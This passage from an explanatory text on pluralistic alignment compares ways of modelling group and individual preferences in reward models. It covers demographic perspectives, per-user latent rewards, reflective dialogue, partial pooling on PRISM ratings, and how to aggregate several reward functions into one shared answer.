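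Fine-tuning on real survey answers can predict responses much more accurately than Demographic Pluralism. Mistral 7B fine-tuned on survey distributions had an error of 0.217 on new questions, compared with 0.292 for Demographic Pluralism. With the other three language models, though, Demographic Pluralism did better than fine-tuning.

The method represents disagreement within a group through differences between the perspectives. Uncertainty within each perspective could in principle represent an individual's ambivalence, but at a temperature of 0.1 almost every simulated person strongly favors one answer. The developer must also choose how much weight to give each group. Equal weights predicted national answers slightly better than population weights, but apparently only because the predictions were worse for the larger groups. This is a reason to distrust those predictions, so it doesn't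 justify giving every group equal weight.

### A reward for each person

Individual rewards avoid the problem of disagreement between group members, but one person's choices are rarely enough to train a language model. Methods from 2024 therefore share most of the reward model between users. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable $z_i$ for each user, a short list of numbers that summarizes what the user's choices reveal about their tastes, and train a reward $r(x,y,z_i)$ that depends on it. PAL (2024) describes each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, which puts it between clustering and full personalization.

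Newer methods address the same problem with less data per person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few example choices. Its reward is $\phi(x,y)^\top\theta_i$, where the features $\phi$ are the same for everyone and only the weights $\theta_i$ differ. Liu and colleagues describe a similar model that combines information about the rater with features of the answer through a low-rank matrix, which limits the differences between people to a few shared dimensions.

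Some models also include a rationality parameter for each rater, which measures how closely that person's choices follow the underlying scores. At zero, the person picks at random. This captures individual ambiguity crudely, because a single parameter per person can't represent someone who is decisive about refusals but indifferent to length.

Blair, Larson and Law took a different approach and asked people to explain their judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, use a conversation as the personal part of the reward model:

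1. The system sorts examples of an AI agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the user a typical example from each. The user says what is good or bad about it.
2. A language model guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others. The user responds and may revise their view.
3. The system shows the user the example it is least sure about and asks for an explanation.
4. The language model reads the whole conversation and judges new examples as acceptable or not.

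In one study, 21 participants judged whether an agent in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully. In another, nine participants chose what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The researchers compared the method, which used GPT-3.5, against GPT-3.5 without the reflective dialogue and against small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

| | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
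|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |
| Agreement between participants (kappa) | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The percentages are accuracy on new examples (balanced accuracy for respectful behaviour, where guessing would score 50%). The pooled network for everyone was useless where people defined respect very differently, but it nearly matched the personal networks on the car dilemmas, where people agreed more. The dialogue method's main advantage is that it needed only four to six examples per person. With 30 labels, even the pooled network beat it by 12 points on the car dilemmas.

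The dialogue can also change the preferences it is meant to record. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the language model suggested features they hadn't considered. Participants labelled the test examples after this conversation, which may have favoured the method that had access to it. Blair and colleagues take the low agreement between participants as evidence of fundamental differences rather than noise. Asking the same people to label some examples again would test that. Their participants came from one university, and neither task involved scoring a chatbot's answers.

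A reward model trained on one person's answers can only be as good as those answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some answers don't reflect a preference. If someone clicks at random, a reward model personalized to them would be useless.

### The group as a starting estimate

A developer can combine group and personal scores by starting with the group's and letting the person's own choices gradually override it. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The earlier formula, which combined a small subgroup's data with an estimate for all nurses, also works for a single nurse.

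Suppose each nurse has a stable tendency $p_i$ to choose short answers, and 60% is the average. Let $V$ be the variance of these tendencies between nurses, and $S$ the average variance within a person, $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. After a nurse has made $n$ choices, the best linear estimate of her tendency is

$$w \times \text{her own share} + (1-w) \times \text{the group share}, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V+S/n}.$$

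Before a nurse has made any choices, $w$ is zero and her estimate is the group's. How quickly her own choices outweigh the group's estimate depends on why the nurses' choices differ. The table shows the estimated probability that a nurse who has chosen the detailed answer every time so far will choose a short one next time.

| How the nurses differ | $V$ | $S$ | No choices yet | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 |
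|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly firm camps | 0.20 | 0.04 | 60% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Some of both | 0.06 | 0.18 | 60% | 45% | 23% | 8% |
| Mostly individual wavering | 0.01 | 0.23 | 60% | 58% | 49% | 32% |

All three groups have the same 60% share, so a group score would treat them alike. When members are firmly divided, a single choice is almost enough to tell which side a nurse is on. One choice reveals little when members mostly waver, and the group share remains the better predictor. To estimate $V$ and $S$, the developer needs several comparable choices from at least some members. The formula also assumes that a nurse's tendency is the same for every question.

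The label matters most at the beginning. If nurses prefer short answers 60% of the time and the whole population 50%, starting from the wrong average shifts the first estimate by 10 percentage points. In the middle row of the table, the shift falls to under 4 points after five choices. A wrong or stereotyped starting point therefore does limited harm to people who keep using the system, but it can still harm those who use it once.

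*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tests partial pooling on real ratings, starting from the average of all raters instead of a group's average. The method takes an ordinary reward model's score $r$ and predicts that person $i$ will rate the answer $a_i r + b_i$ on PRISM's 100-point scale. It estimates the slope $a_i$ and offset $b_i$ from the person's earlier ratings and pulls both towards the population's values, using the same kind of weight. The reward model is not changed.

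| How the slope and offset were estimated | Typical error (RMSE) for 1,394 raters |
|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 25.5 points |
| From each person's ratings alone | 23.7 points |
| Partial pooling | 23.3 points |

Partial pooling mainly helped people with few ratings. It was better than the common estimate once each person had five ratings, while separate estimates needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings per person, partial pooling did worse than the common estimate. It also made predictions worse for 28% of people, and Raj warns that it can pull unusual raters with few ratings too far towards the average.

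Most of the gain came from the offset, so the method mainly learned how generously people use the scale. The method hardly changes which answer a person should get, because a straight line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.3% both with and without personal estimates. Reversing the order for someone who prefers detailed answers would require a reward whose features or weights differ between people, as in the methods from 2024.

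Starting from demographic groups would probably have added little here. Raj checked six attributes. Only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it explained under 2% of the variation in offsets. On political questions, where party predicts opinions well, a group average would be a better starting point.

### When everyone must get the same answer

If an answer is for one nurse, the developer can use her own reward. But a hospital leaflet has to suit all its readers, and then even a perfect set of rewards doesn't determine what to write. Suppose an ensemble has three reward functions, which could equally stand for three kinds of people:

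| Reward function | Weight | Answer $A$ | Answer $B$ | Answer $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 15% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Lowest score | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A majority vote selects $A$, the highest average selects $B$, and protecting the worst-off selects $C$. Pairwise calibration supports only the vote, because calibration depends on which answer each function scores higher, not by how much. Dividing all of function 2's scores by ten changes none of its votes, but it moves the highest average from $B$ to $A$. To use averages or protect the worst-off, a developer needs evidence that a point from one function means as much as a point from another, and choices between pairs don't provide it.

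Anyone using individual rewards must also choose whose rewards to include. Wu and Bodhwani note that predicting individual users accurately doesn't show that a system represents the wider population. If mostly younger nurses use the chatbot, accurate rewards for every user would still be a poor basis for the leaflet.

Halpern and colleagues suggest that, on highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer or sometimes a refusal may be better than an answer that reflects the population's views. They add that seemingly neutral wording can itself be biased, and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.
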